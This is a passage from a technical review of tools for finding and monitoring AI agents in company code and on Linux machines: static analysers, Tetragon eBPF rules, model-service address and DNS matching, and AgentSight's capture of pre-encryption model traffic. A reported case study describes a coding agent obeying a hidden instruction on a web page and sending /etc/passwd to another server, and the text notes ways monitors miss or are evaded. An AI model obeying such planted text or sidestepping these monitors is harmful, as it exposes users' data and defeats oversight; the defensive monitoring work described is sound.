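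The researchers read 100 of the reports and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the 27 errors, AgentFlow had found a real path to a tool but overestimated how dangerous the tool was. Examples include a restricted calculator and a tool that only reads files. The path was therefore correct in 98 of the 100 reports. This is good evidence that the connections AgentFlow reports as risks usually exist, but the check did not cover the rest of the graph.

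The researchers also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not reported, and found that it had missed a risk in nine of them. This 9 percent is a share of the unreported agents examined, not of all risks. The paper does not give the total number of unreported agents with powerful tools. If they greatly outnumber the reported agents, AgentFlow could have missed more risks than it found.

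The results also vary by framework. AgentFlow reported a risk in 14 percent of the projects that use the OpenAI Agents SDK and in 1 percent of those that use CrewAI. CrewAI programs may be safer, or AgentFlow may miss more of their risks because it has rules for only 15 constructs in CrewAI, compared with 48 in the OpenAI framework. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

On a server with 128 processor cores, the median project took 14 seconds to analyse, and 95 percent finished within 164 seconds. The paper gives no failure rate for the full corpus. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes a related static analyser that processed 67 repositories in 51 minutes on an ordinary laptop. It starts from sensitive operations, such as running a command, and looks for evidence that an agent can influence them. A company could run either analyser on a regular schedule.

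### What three available scanners extract

Security teams can already install Agentic Radar and scanners from Trusera and Cisco. Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with the Trusera and Cisco scanners and a tool from Drako by generating bills of materials for 100 projects. AgentFlow completed 98 of them, listing 2,295 components and 1,008 links. The researchers counted the results using their own categories, which suit AgentFlow. The counts also need some care because the paper does not explain why AgentFlow's total for prompts fell from 599 in the earlier comparison to 434 here, even though these 100 projects include all 60 from that comparison.

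Trusera's *AI-BOM* searches for the widest range of items: model providers, agent frameworks, model names, API keys, MCP configurations, AI containers and the addresses of model services. By default it matches text patterns, which makes it fast and lets it cover seven programming languages. The "--deep" option adds a syntax-tree search for Python.

In the comparison, Trusera's scanner listed 3,615 items, the most of any tool, but no agents and no links. Most were models, software packages and similar items. Wang and colleagues describe the scanner as based on syntax trees but do not say whether they switched on its deep search, so the result may reflect its default setting more than what it can do.

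Cisco's *AI BOM* works at all three depths to some extent. According to the documentation for an earlier version, the scanner works out the full name of each function or class in Python code and compares it with a catalogue of framework components. It then inspects an agent's arguments to infer which tools, models and memory the agent uses. The current version, from November 2026, adds a language model that checks every candidate and looks for components that the earlier steps missed. Every scan requires this model, which can run on the company's own hardware.

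The version of Cisco's scanner that Wang and colleagues tested showed little about how AI components work together, although Cisco says in *Know Your AI Stack* that the tool provides the context needed to understand this. It listed 17 agents in the 100 projects, while AgentFlow found 784. It also listed 22 links, 20 of which joined an agent to its model. Cisco has released new versions since, so these figures may not describe the current one. A company can test the current version with a command in the scanner that measures precision and recall against a list the company has labelled by hand.

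Agentic Radar draws a program's workflow and lists its tools, the tools' known vulnerabilities, and its MCP servers. It supports LangGraph, CrewAI, the OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen and n8n, a service for building automations by connecting steps on a screen. The user has to name the framework when starting a scan, so Agentic Radar is better suited to examining an agent that has already been found than to searching many unfamiliar repositories.

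A bill of materials can be short enough to read at a glance. The example in Drako's *Agent BOM* lists three agents, 12 tools, two models, an MCP server and four prompts. Drako's tool also infers from the tools' code whether the agents can use files, use the network or execute code. In the comparison it listed 141 agents, but the researchers found that it did not connect the agents to their tools.

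A broad scanner such as Trusera's is a reasonable choice for a first search of an organisation's code, because it can quickly pick out the repositories that deserve attention. AgentFlow's slower analysis makes more sense for those repositories, where the team needs to know which agent can reach which tool.

### Limits that better analysis could remove

AgentFlow analyses only Python code and supports five frameworks. It has no rules for AutoGen or Google's Agent Development Kit, both of which Hou and colleagues' analyser covers. Adding a language or framework takes work but no new method, and someone has to update the rules whenever a framework changes. Cisco's scanner reads seven languages, but it recognises agent constructors and agent loops by rule only in Python. In the other six, it finds imported packages and model names, and relies on its language model for much of the rest.

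Companies also write their own wrappers around frameworks. If every team creates agents by calling an internal function named `make_assistant`, a scanner that looks for `Agent` may find the one call inside that function and miss the hundred places that use the function. Wang and colleagues list custom wrappers among the main causes of the nine missed risks. Cisco lets users add their own components to its catalogue or label them with a comment in the code, which solves the problem for wrappers that the security team knows about.

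The home-made script from the first section uses no framework. If it calls its model with a plain HTTP request, its dependency list may contain nothing related to AI, and AgentFlow has no construct to recognise. Trusera's search for the addresses of model services could find the request if the address is in the code, but this would show only that the script calls a model, not that it is an agent.

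Hou and colleagues show how a scanner could recognise the loop too. Their analyser looks for agents that might never stop, so it records loops, model calls, tool calls and growing message histories, whether a framework or the developer supplies them. One of their examples has nearly the same structure as the home-made script. It is a hand-written loop that calls a model, adds the reply to the history and continues for as long as the model's replies contain tool calls.

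On manual review, 68 of their 74 reports were correct, but the reports were of loops without an effective limit, so the figure doesn't measure how well the method finds agents. All 6,549 of their projects also used a known framework somewhere. Nobody has yet measured how well such a search finds home-made agents in ordinary company code, where many harmless programs also call a service repeatedly and save the replies.

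In 67 agent repositories, including coding agents and other large systems with their own architecture, Cui's analyser found 23,866 sensitive operations and linked only 3.14 percent of them to a framework construct. Many of the others may have nothing to do with an agent, so the figure does not mean that scanners miss 97 percent of tools. Even so, knowledge of popular frameworks explained very little of what the code could do, which suggests that much of it lies outside the constructs that a scanner knows.

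Cisco's scanner can scan every repository in a company's GitHub organisation, but it will not find code in a contractor's account or a folder on a laptop. Better analysis would not help, because the scanner has no access to that code.

AgentFlow excludes finished products such as Claude Code, whose source code is not normally in the repositories of the companies that use them. Commit and configuration traces are better evidence of coding agents. AgentFlow also excludes low-code agents, which people assemble in a service such as Dify instead of writing a program. Trusera's tool and Agentic Radar can find some low-code agents by reading n8n workflows, and Trusera's can also fetch the workflows from a running n8n server. A scan of the company's code will not find an agent that exists only inside a vendor's service.

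### Limits that come from reading code

Even a perfect analyser could read only what exists before the program runs. *Agents as Software* (2026) lists prompts, tool descriptions, policies, memory and retrieval settings, and workflow structure, but many agents get some of these only after they start.

In the two-agent example, the repository contains the email server's address but not the server's code. The server's operator could add a tool that deletes messages without changing the repository. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines an agent bill of materials to include the prompts in use, the initial contents of memory and the connected MCP servers. Agent Audit has a separate command that supplies some of this missing information by connecting to a running MCP server and listing its tools, rather than by reading code.

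Other programs assemble whole agents at run time. A customer-service platform, for example, might store each client's prompt and tools in a database and create an agent when a conversation begins. The code then shows only that the program can create agents, not how many it creates or what they may do. A better analyser could trace the prompt and tools if they were written elsewhere in the code instead.

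Source code also does not show whether anyone runs it. AgentFlow analyses the latest version of a project's main branch, but the company may have abandoned the project or may be running an older version with different tools. Cisco's scanner can read container images, the packages from which containers start. An image is closer to what a company deploys than a repository is, but it can also sit unused.

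Like a commit trace, an agent program found in source code does not show which machines run it. The program may be running on fifty servers or none, and a security team has to observe the machines themselves to find out.

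## Recognising agents from process and connection events: eBPF and Tetragon

Any program, including a home-made script, makes system calls when it starts another program, opens a file or connects to a service. A security team can use eBPF to record these events on a Linux machine without changing the programs, then search the records for signs of an agent.

Tetragon is an open-source security monitor that uses eBPF. It is used mainly in Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many servers. Tetragon does not label agents, so the security team has to supply rules to identify them in its records.

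### How eBPF turns an event into a record

Recording a network connection takes five steps:

1. Tetragon loads a small program into the kernel, which requires administrator-level rights.
2. The kernel's verifier examines every path the program could take. It rejects the program unless it can establish that the program will finish and will read only memory that it may read.
3. Tetragon attaches the program to an event, such as a call to `tcp_connect`, the kernel function that opens a TCP connection. The kernel then runs the program whenever any process on the machine calls that function.
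4. The program reads the details of the call, including the remote address, and compares them with a filter.
5. If the connection passes the filter, the program writes a record to a memory buffer. Tetragon's monitoring service, which runs outside the kernel, reads the buffer, adds details of the container and writes the result to a log.

The verifier protects the machine against crashes and endless loops. It does not check whether someone has a good reason to monitor the machine, so Linux restricts who may load eBPF programs.

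Tetragon's *Concepts* describes three kinds of attachment point. Tracepoints are places in the kernel that stay the same across versions. Kprobes can attach to any kernel function, but a new kernel version may change the function. Uprobes attach to functions in ordinary programs and libraries, and a software update can break the uprobe. Users choose the attachment points and filters in a file called a tracing policy.

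Tetragon's *Use Cases* warns that recording every file access creates a large number of events, and that discarding the unwanted ones afterwards adds unnecessary overhead. A policy can reduce this overhead by filtering inside the kernel, for example to record only writes to one file or only accesses under one directory.

A narrow filter can also miss the agents that a team is trying to discover. Vaughan's *eBPF Runtime Observability for Codex CLI* gives an example policy that records files and connections opened by the Codex program at its usual locations. The policy is useful for watching Codex, but it records nothing about a home-made agent. As written, it also omits files and connections opened by the shells that Codex starts. To discover unknown agents, a team needs to start with broader records, such as every program start and every connection that leaves the cluster.

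### The events that matter

Four kinds of event are useful for finding agents:

| Event | What the record contains | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Program start | Path, arguments, working directory, user ID, time | A known coding agent |
| Child process | The same fields, and a link to the parent | A Python script running shell commands |
| File access | Path, and whether the program read or wrote | Use of an agent's settings folder |
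| Connection | Local and remote addresses and ports | A call to a model service |

Tetragon records program starts and exits by default, including the link between parent and child. File and connection events each need a tracing policy.

Coding agents produce many of these events. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, recorded Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex for the security company Sysdig. In one session, an agent went through its loop five times in ten seconds, each time starting a shell, running one command and going back to the model. The developer saw one reply, while the kernel recorded 64 program starts and several outgoing connections.

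The three agents keep their settings in `.claude`, `.gemini` and `.codex` in the user's home directory, so file events can help identify them. A backup program may read the same folders, so the team also has to check which program opened the files. Tetragon's example file policy matches the path that a program uses, so it doesn't record access to the same file through a different path, such as a hard link.

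### One container from its start to a model call

Suppose a company runs an agent that sorts support tickets. It is a Python program in a container, and Kubernetes runs the container inside a pod, a group of one or more containers that share a network address. With a connection policy loaded, Tetragon's compact output could look like this, with the pod's name shortened:

```
process  support/tickets-7c9d  /usr/bin/python3 /app/run.py
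connect  support/tickets-7c9d  /usr/bin/python3 tcp 10.244.0.6:34965 -> 160.79.104.10:443
sendmsg  support/tickets-7c9d  /usr/bin/python3 tcp 10.244.0.6:34965 -> 160.79.104.10:443 bytes 5210
process  support/tickets-7c9d  /bin/bash -c "grep refund /data/tickets.txt"
process  support/tickets-7c9d  /usr/bin/grep refund /data/tickets.txt
exit     support/tickets-7c9d  /usr/bin/grep refund /data/tickets.txt 0
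sendmsg  support/tickets-7c9d  /usr/bin/python3 tcp 10.244.0.6:34965 -> 160.79.104.10:443 bytes 6874
```

Python starts, connects to an address that belongs to Anthropic and sends 5,210 bytes. It then starts a shell, which searches a file for the word "refund". After the search ends, Python sends a larger message over the same connection. An agent loop would produce this pattern if it added the command's output to the conversation and sent everything back to the model.

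The program calls the model twice, but the connection appears only once. Hernández and Lo Prete found that coding agents keep a connection to their model service open, so a count of connections can greatly understate the number of model calls. If the agent connected before the team loaded the policy, no connection event appears until the agent reconnects.

The full record of each event contains more than the compact line. For the shell, the useful fields would be:

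| Field | Value in the example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Binary and arguments | `/bin/bash`, with the grep command | Shows what the agent ran |
| `exec_id` and `parent_exec_id` | Two long codes | Link the shell to the Python program |
| Pod and namespace | `tickets-7c9d` in `support` | Show where the program ran |
| Container image | The company's ticket image | Leads back to the build and its source code |
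| Workload | `tickets`, a Deployment | Groups identical copies of the program |
| Node name and time | One server, at one moment | Locate the event |

The `exec_id` identifies a single execution of a program. In Tetragon's published examples, it is an encoded string containing the server's name, a timestamp and the process number. The process number alone would not be enough, because Linux reuses numbers and a process can replace its program while keeping its number. In one example, a shell replaces itself with the download program curl, and both have process number 52699 but different `exec_id` values.

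Every connection record also includes the `exec_id` of the program that opened it, so the team can link the call to Anthropic to `/app/run.py` and link the shell command to the same script through its parent process. Alibaba Cloud's *Fields in Tetragon runtime logs* lists the same identifiers alongside the addresses and ports, so a company can keep these links when it sends the records to a separate log service.

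The workload field connects these records to an inventory. A Deployment is a Kubernetes object that keeps a chosen number of identical pods running and replaces those that fail. If fifty pods belong to the `tickets` Deployment, the inventory can list one agent program with fifty running copies. *AI Workload Discovery* (Rozen, 2026) notes that a cloud provider's network logs do not easily provide this link, because they record addresses without naming the pod.

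The records are less helpful for finding the person responsible. They include a field for the user who originally logged in, but in Tetragon's examples it holds 4294967295, the value Linux uses when it has no record of a login. This is normal for a program that Kubernetes started, so the team has to find the owner through the pod's labels, the Deployment's history or the image's source code.

A shell inside a container does not by itself suggest an agent. iximiuz Labs' *Exploring Tetragon* shows a container that runs several setup scripts and small utilities before it starts the web server nginx. The ticket program looks like an agent because the same process starts the shell and calls a model service. To recognise it automatically, the team needs a rule for the program, the service or both.

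### Matching the name of the program

The simplest rule compares the name of each started program with a list. Agent Assembly's *aa-ebpf*, a set of eBPF monitoring components at an early alpha stage, includes a classifier of this kind. It removes the folder from the program's path and looks for an exact match with one of five names:

| Program name | Agent reported |
|---|---|
| `claude` | Claude Code |
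| `codex` | Codex |
| `copilot` | GitHub Copilot |
| `windsurf` or `cascade` | Windsurf Cascade |

The classifier would report `/usr/local/bin/claude` as Claude Code. It would also report any unrelated program named `cascade`. One of its tests confirms that `python3` produces no match, so it would miss the ticket agent and the home-made script from the first section. Adding `python3` to the list would flag every Python program in the company.

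Some finished products have the same problem. Hernández and Lo Prete found that Codex is a program with its own path, but Gemini CLI is a script that runs in Node.js, a general-purpose system for running JavaScript. In kernel events, it appears as `node`, as do thousands of unrelated tools. Claude Code comes bundled with Bun, another JavaScript system, at a path that depends on the installation.

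Published rules from Elastic, a search and security company, deal with this by checking more fields. One rule, *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass*, recognises Claude Code by the name `claude`, by a path that contains one of its installation folders, or by a Node command that contains its package name, `@anthropic-ai/claude-code`. The rule has similar patterns for Codex, Gemini CLI, Copilot and OpenCode.

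The rule raises an alert only when somebody starts one of these agents with an option that switches off its permission checks. A team that wants an inventory could keep the patterns that recognise the agents and drop that condition. Some of the patterns would then need testing, because the one for Codex also matches any Node command with an argument that ends in `/codex`.

Another Elastic rule, *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity*, is meant to recognise agents that developers write themselves. It looks for Python and Node commands that contain words such as "langchain", "crewai" or "openai". It would match a command that runs `crewai_bot.py` but not `python3 /app/run.py`, even if `run.py` imports CrewAI, because the import happens inside Python and does not appear in the command.

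File events can fill part of this gap, because Python normally reads a framework's files from disk when it imports the framework. Loading LangChain's agent module is much better evidence of an agent than the process name `python3`, but it isn't proof, because a test or an unused import can load the module without running an agent. Rozen therefore overstates the case in saying that a process that has loaded it is unambiguously an AI agent. A rule based on these events would also miss the home-made script, which uses no framework.

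### What Sysdig and Falco publish

Falco is an open-source tool that compares events from the Linux kernel with security rules, and Sysdig sells a product based on it. Hernández and Lo Prete wrote rules for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex that detect four things: installing an agent, using another program to read its settings, reading sensitive files, and switching off the agent's safety controls. Sysdig supplies the rules to paying customers, and the article does not include their text.

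The installation rule is the most relevant to an inventory. It raises an alert when a package manager, download tool or installer script starts a process that matches the installation of a known agent. It can't detect agents installed before the monitoring began. If a container image already includes the agent, the installation happened on the machine that built the image, which may not be monitored.

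Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* describes the fields that customers can use in their own rules. Sysdig identifies a coding agent when its session starts and links every descendant process to that session. If Claude Code starts a shell and the shell starts grep, Sysdig treats both as Claude Code's activity. A rule that matched only the name `claude` would not link the shell or grep to Claude Code.

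Sysdig uses the same method for five platforms that companies can host themselves, including n8n and Langflow. The result is harder to interpret here because one n8n process may run several agents, or only ordinary workflows with no model in them. The process record shows where the platform runs, but the team has to inspect its workflows to count the agents.

Other fields contain the model, the user's account and the configured MCP servers. Sysdig reads some of these details from the agent's session transcripts and settings files because kernel events do not contain them in a usable form. A company that uses only process and connection events should expect a less detailed inventory.

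Falco also has an open-source project for coding agents, Prempti, but it does not use eBPF. *Introducing Prempti* (Grasso, 2026), published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, describes a service that receives each tool call from the agent before the call runs, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Someone has to install Prempti beside the agent, so it cannot discover agents that the company doesn't know about. In May 2026, according to the same article, it supported only Claude Code.

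### Matching the address of the service

A rule for model services compares the remote address in each connection record with a list of known model service addresses. It does not depend on the program's name, so it can find both the ticket agent and the home-made script. Rozen writes that a container that regularly calls a known model service is almost certainly an AI workload. This is reasonable, but many AI workloads, such as a program that only summarises customer emails, are not agents.

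Address matching works best when a provider uses its own fixed addresses. Anthropic's *IP addresses* lists two IPv4 ranges and one IPv6 range where its services receive connections. The example address, 160.79.104.10, is in one of them, and Netify's *160.79.104.10* reports that it appears to serve only Claude. Netify also lists claude.ai among the names at that address, so a match on a laptop could come from an agent or from a person using the chat site in a browser.

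Such a list needs regular updates. In June 2026, the Chinese version of the page, Anthropic's *IP 地址*, gave only one IPv4 range for incoming connections. A rule with only that range would miss connections to the other range listed on the current English page. The page also lists the ranges Anthropic uses to send requests to other companies' servers, and those belong in a different rule.

rig-research's *Pitfall* (2026), an anonymous account, contradicts the address ranges that Anthropic publishes. It describes a Kubernetes rule that allowed connections only to an Anthropic range and blocked every call to Anthropic's API, reportedly because the calls went to addresses of Cloudflare, a content-delivery network. Anthropic's own page is the better source, but a team can check by looking up `api.anthropic.com` from its own cluster and comparing the result with the published list.

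A list of addresses is harder to build for OpenAI. Its *Network recommendations for ChatGPT errors on web and apps* lists domain names for companies to allow, and gives IP addresses only for voice calls. The addresses in *IP egress ranges* are for requests that OpenAI's products send to other companies, so they don't identify calls from an agent to OpenAI.

Model services inside large clouds are even harder to recognise by address. DefendAI's *AgentDiscover Scanner* says that Amazon's Bedrock service uses hundreds of changing addresses from Amazon's general pool, with no published range of its own. A program that reaches Bedrock privately still opens a connection, but to a private address that no public list contains. The same page therefore overstates the problem when it says that private connections to Bedrock never appear in the computer's list of connections.

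Shared addresses also cause false matches. DefendAI's sample output lists a connection from the Mail program on port 993, which is used for fetching email, as Google AI. Mail was almost certainly checking a Gmail account at an address that Google also uses for AI. Requiring port 443, which web services use, would have avoided this mistake, but it would not distinguish two web services that share both an address and a port.

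If an agent calls a model through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, neither an address list nor a proxy log can be used to identify the provider. A company may also run its own gateway inside the cluster to pass model calls to a provider. The example policy in Tetragon's *Network Monitoring* ignores all traffic within the cluster, and on a single machine it ignores connections from the machine to itself. With those settings, Tetragon would not record calls to the internal gateway or to a model on the same machine. Before using the policy, a team should add an exception for any gateway or model server it knows about.

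### What DNS records add

A record of a DNS lookup can show which service a program was trying to reach when the address alone doesn't identify it. If the monitor records the name the ticket agent looks up and the address returned, it can attach that name to a connection the same process opens to that address shortly afterwards.

In an example from Telegen's *Network Observability*, an eBPF monitor records the name requested in a DNS lookup, the two addresses returned, the process number and the pod. Tetragon's connection events contain only addresses, not names. At Tetragon's launch, Isovalent, the company that created it, included DNS records and analysis of TLS connections among the paid edition's additional features.

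A team that matches connections by domain name instead of IP address can use a much longer list of services. Elastic's rule *Connection to Common Large Language Model Endpoints* matches more than 120 name patterns, including those for OpenRouter and other gateways. Its pattern for Bedrock, `bedrock-runtime.*.amazonaws.com`, still works when the IP addresses change.

Elastic wrote this rule to find malware that uses language models, so it covers scripting tools such as Python but leaves out programs that carry Anthropic's trusted signature. A home-made Python agent can therefore trigger the rule, while a signed copy of Claude Code does not. A rule based on program names would do the opposite. The list also contains `api.cloudflare.com`, which administrators use to manage ordinary Cloudflare services, so a company would need to edit the list before using it to count agents.

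Elastic's rule *GenAI Process Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain* works on macOS and Windows but not on Linux. Its code includes a comment to revisit Linux DNS events when they become available. A team using eBPF on Linux can reuse the rule's list of names but has to collect the DNS records with another tool.

A domain name can still be too broad to identify an agent. According to OpenAI's network page, Codex exchanges model traffic with `chatgpt.com`, which is also the domain of the chat website. Combining the domain name with the name of the program that opened the connection lets the team tell Codex apart from a browser.

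DNS evidence is sometimes missing. A program may reuse a saved answer, or another process on the machine may make the request for it. Some programs encrypt their DNS requests, which hides the name from a monitor that reads ordinary DNS traffic. Canale and Soulis measured how much their detector lost without this evidence.

A monitor that missed the DNS request can usually still read the server's name at the start of the TLS connection. If the service uses Encrypted Client Hello, the monitor sees at most a general name for the network that hosts the service. People who want to avoid detection can also rename their programs or send the traffic through a relay.

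### Which machines eBPF covers

One copy of Tetragon can monitor every ordinary container on a Linux server, because they share its kernel. The developers of the ticket agent do not have to change their code or add anything to their pod. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so it needs its own copy of Tetragon.

Tetragon needs extensive rights to do this. Its example for Docker, which runs containers on a single machine, starts Tetragon as a privileged container with access to the host's processes. Some companies will not allow such a container on sensitive servers, and an employee without administrator rights cannot set up Tetragon.

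Managed serverless platforms, such as AWS Lambda, run a customer's code on machines that the cloud provider controls, so the customer usually cannot load eBPF programs there. An agent on such a platform may call the same model and use the same tools as the ticket agent without producing any records that the company's Tetragon can collect.

Many developers use macOS or Windows laptops, where Linux eBPF tools do not run directly. DefendAI's scanner skips its eBPF layer on both systems. Vaughan mentions Apple's Endpoint Security Framework as a partial alternative for macOS. Microsoft began an open-source eBPF project for Windows in 2021, but it is less mature than the Linux version and offers far fewer attachment points, mainly for network events. A policy that attaches to a Linux kernel function will not work on Windows. For now, eBPF is a practical way to find agents on Linux servers and workstations,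 but a company needs other tools for most of its laptops.

Even on a supported server, the monitoring service can miss events. The buffer between the kernel and the service has a fixed size, so if a busy server produces records faster than the service reads them, the buffer fills and new records are lost. An agent that runs for hours will probably leave enough other records for the team to find it, but a script that runs for two seconds may not. The team should monitor the count of lost events, because without it they can't tell whether a gap in the log means that nothing happened or that the service fell behind.

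Isovalent reports that tracing every program start with Tetragon 1.0 adds less than 2 percent overhead. The company was testing its own product, and the result does not cover policies that also record files and connections. A team that wants those events should measure the overhead on its own servers, particularly on machines that open many files.

Tetragon's connection events also do not contain the conversation between an agent and its model, because the agent encrypts each request before passing it to the kernel.

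## Reading model traffic before it is encrypted: AgentSight

Before a program encrypts a request to its model, the request is ordinary text in the program's memory, and an eBPF program can copy it. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built AgentSight, an open-source monitor that does this. It also links each reply from the model to the commands, file accesses and connections that follow.

The text shows how a program uses its model, which connection records cannot show. The ticket agent and a program that summarises emails may both be Python processes that call Anthropic. The summariser sends an email and an instruction. An agent's requests usually also list the tools the model can choose from, or contain the results of earlier commands. For *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, the security vendor Chaser Systems decrypted the traffic of seven coding agents between July and September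 2025. Claude Code's requests contained the whole history of prompts and tool calls, along with a long list of available tools.

### Where the probes attach

Many Linux programs use the OpenSSL library for TLS. To send a request, the program calls the library's `SSL_write` function and gives it the location and length of the text. AgentSight attaches a uprobe to the start of that function and copies the text before OpenSSL encrypts it.

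To read a reply, the program calls `SSL_read`, which decrypts the incoming data and places it in the program's memory. The probe copies the text when the function returns, because the text may not be in memory before then. Model services often send a reply in many small pieces, which AgentSight's monitoring service joins together.

This method needs no proxy and no change to the agent, and the uprobe also records which process sent the request. Chaser Systems used a proxy and found that some parts of the coding agents ignored the proxy settings. For most of the agents, installing the certificate needed for decryption took a lot of trial and error.

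A second set of probes, placed in the kernel, records program starts, opened files and connections. AgentSight filters these events inside the kernel and keeps only those from a chosen agent and its descendant processes.

### Linking a reply to a command

AgentSight uses three clues to connect the two streams. The first is whether the process that acted descends from the agent. The second is whether the action happened within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply. The third is whether a command, file name or web address in the reply reappears in the details of a later event.

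Suppose the developer from the first section runs the home-made script to repair failing tests. A simplified trace, with invented times and process numbers, could look like this:

| Time | Process | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | `python3` (4120) | `SSL_write`: a request to fix the failing tests |
| 2,310 ms | `python3` (4120) | `SSL_read`: a reply with the command `pytest tests/test_dates.py` |
| 2,350 ms | `bash` (4188), child of 4120 | Starts with that command |
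| 2,420 ms | `backup` (4190), child of 1 | Opens `notes.txt` |
| 9,800 ms | `pytest` (4189), child of 4188 | Opens `tests/dates.json` |
| 11,200 ms | `python3` (4120) | `SSL_write`: the earlier messages and the result "2 failed" |

All three clues link the shell to the reply. The shell is a child of the script, it started 40 milliseconds after the reply, and its command matches the one in the reply. The backup program also acted within the time window, but the filter discards it because it does not descend from the script. When pytest opens `dates.json` seven seconds later, the window has closed and the file does not appear in the reply, so only ancestry connects the event to the script, through the shell.

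The last event shows that the script sent the command's result back to the model. Together, these events meet all three tests for an agent. Tetragon's records would have shown the shell and the connection, but not that the model chose the command.

Zheng and colleagues write that the three clues "definitively establish causal relationships". That claim is too strong, because an agent may run two similar commands at once, or start a background job that does its work minutes later. The paper gives no error rate for the links and doesn't explain what AgentSight does when the clues conflict.

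### What the evaluation measured

Zheng and colleagues timed three tasks with Claude Code, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

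The abstract's figure of less than 3 percent overhead is based on the average of the three tasks, 2.9 percent, but two of them exceeded 3 percent. The paper does not report how much the times varied between runs. A model can take longer or use more steps on one run than on the next, so some of the 1.1-second difference in the code-writing task may be due to chance.

AgentSight's later documentation misstates the result. *agentsight 0.2.25*, by eunomia-bpf, the open-source group that maintains the tool, refers to less than 3 percent "CPU overhead". The researchers measured elapsed time, which can differ from CPU overhead because a monitor on a machine with idle cores can use a lot of processor time without delaying the agent.

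In one of the paper's three case studies, the researchers told a coding agent to download and build a C project. The project's README led to a web page with a hidden instruction to send `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists the machine's user accounts, to another server. The page presented this as a necessary step in the build, and the agent carried it out.

AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which a person could read in a few minutes. It then gave the merged trace to a second language model prompted to act as a security analyst, which reported an attack with high confidence. But this was a single attack that the researchers had designed, and they report no harmless sessions, so the result doesn't show how often the second model raises false alarms. They also did not test whether a hidden instruction could mislead the second model, which may read the same text as the agent.

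The other cases involved wasted work. A research agent built with CrewAI kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and AgentSight's second model identified the loop. Six Claude Code agents working on one project produced 3,153 events after merging, which showed that some agents were waiting for files that others had locked.

In every case, the researchers already knew which agent they wanted to watch. The paper evaluates the monitoring of known agents and doesn't report precision or recall for discovering unknown ones.

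The probes can record agents that nobody selected, unless the user restricts them to one process. In a test described in eunomia-bpf's *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (2026), a probe on Claude Code's program file recorded 2,985 events from the session under study and 103 from another Claude Code process on the same machine. A probe on a shared OpenSSL file would cover every process that uses it, including home-made agents. Nobody has published a measurement of how many agents such a search would find.

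### What AgentSight's discovery command finds

AgentSight's 2026 releases include a command called `discover`, but in the version documented in eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 0.2.9* (2026) it doesn't use eBPF. It searches the folders where the system looks for commands and checks for three names:

| Agent reported | Command that AgentSight looks for |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | `claude` |
| Gemini CLI | `gemini` |
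| OpenClaw | `docker` |

OpenClaw is an agent that can run in a Docker container. Since the command checks only for Docker, it marks OpenClaw as available on any machine that has Docker, even if OpenClaw is not there. It also can't detect whether Claude Code or Gemini CLI is running, and it has no entry that could match a home-made agent.

The documentation for version 0.2.25 adds `top`, a live list of agent sessions that uses eBPF. The overview in eunomia-bpf's later *agentsight 1.0.29* no longer mentions `discover`. In that release, `top` also works without eBPF on Windows, macOS and Linux by reading the session files that products such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI save on the machine. A background service can continue monitoring between sessions.

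Reading session files is a practical way to cover laptops where Linux eBPF doesn't run. AgentSight also uses this method to support the code editor Cursor, because Cursor's encryption functions are in a program without function names and its messages are in a binary format that AgentSight can't interpret as model calls. But the method only works for products whose session file format AgentSight supports. It doesn't work for the home-made script, which saves no session file.

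Alibaba Cloud has a different eBPF tool that is also called AgentSight. According to Alibaba Cloud's *How to use AgentSight*, the tool's `discover` command looks for running agents by matching their command lines against rules. The built-in rules cover Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and several others. A company can add rules in its own configuration file, but that file replaces all the built-in rules. If an administrator adds a rule for one agent without copying the built-in rules, the tool stops finding the others.

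The Alibaba tool has a separate list of web domains whose traffic it captures. By default the list covers OpenAI and Bailian, Alibaba's own model service, so the tool can find a Claude Code process but won't capture its calls to Anthropic until someone adds Anthropic's domain.

### How an update hid Claude Code's traffic

AgentSight's probes must be attached to the right function, which became harder to find when Anthropic changed how it packaged Claude Code. Older versions loaded OpenSSL from a separate file, where AgentSight could look up `SSL_write` by name. Version 2.1.39 was a single program containing its own copy of BoringSSL, a fork of OpenSSL, with the function names removed, so AgentSight's standard probe captured nothing from it.

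The developers solved this by comparing Claude Code with Bun, the open-source JavaScript system inside it:

1. They downloaded a version of Bun that still had its function names and located `SSL_read`, `SSL_write` and a third BoringSSL function.
2. They copied the first bytes of each function and searched for the same bytes in Claude Code. The pattern for `SSL_read` matched one place, but the pattern for `SSL_write` matched 13, because many functions begin in the same way.
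3. They compared distances. In Bun, `SSL_write` starts 3,232 bytes after `SSL_read`, and one of the 13 matches in Claude Code was exactly that far from its `SSL_read`.

AgentSight now tries this search when it can't find the function by name. The patterns depend on the exact bytes in the program, so a new version of Bun or different build settings may require new patterns.

After finding the function, the developers still got no traffic when they limited the capture to the name `claude`. The filter compared the thread's name instead of the program's, and Claude Code sends its traffic from a thread (a separate line of work inside the process) called "HTTP Client".

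A 60-second capture without the filter then contained usage reports but none of the conversation, because no new request to the model started during the recording. The developers at first concluded that Claude Code encrypted its conversations in some other way, and they spent considerable effort looking for it. A later capture contained 12 requests to the model, all through the functions they had already found. A short capture can therefore miss an agent that is running but idle.

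### Programs that need other probes

Some programs never call `SSL_write`. Go programs usually use Go's own TLS code, and many Rust programs use a library called rustls. The maker of Heron, another monitor for model traffic, acknowledges on Product Hunt that probes on `SSL_read` and `SSL_write` do not cover either.

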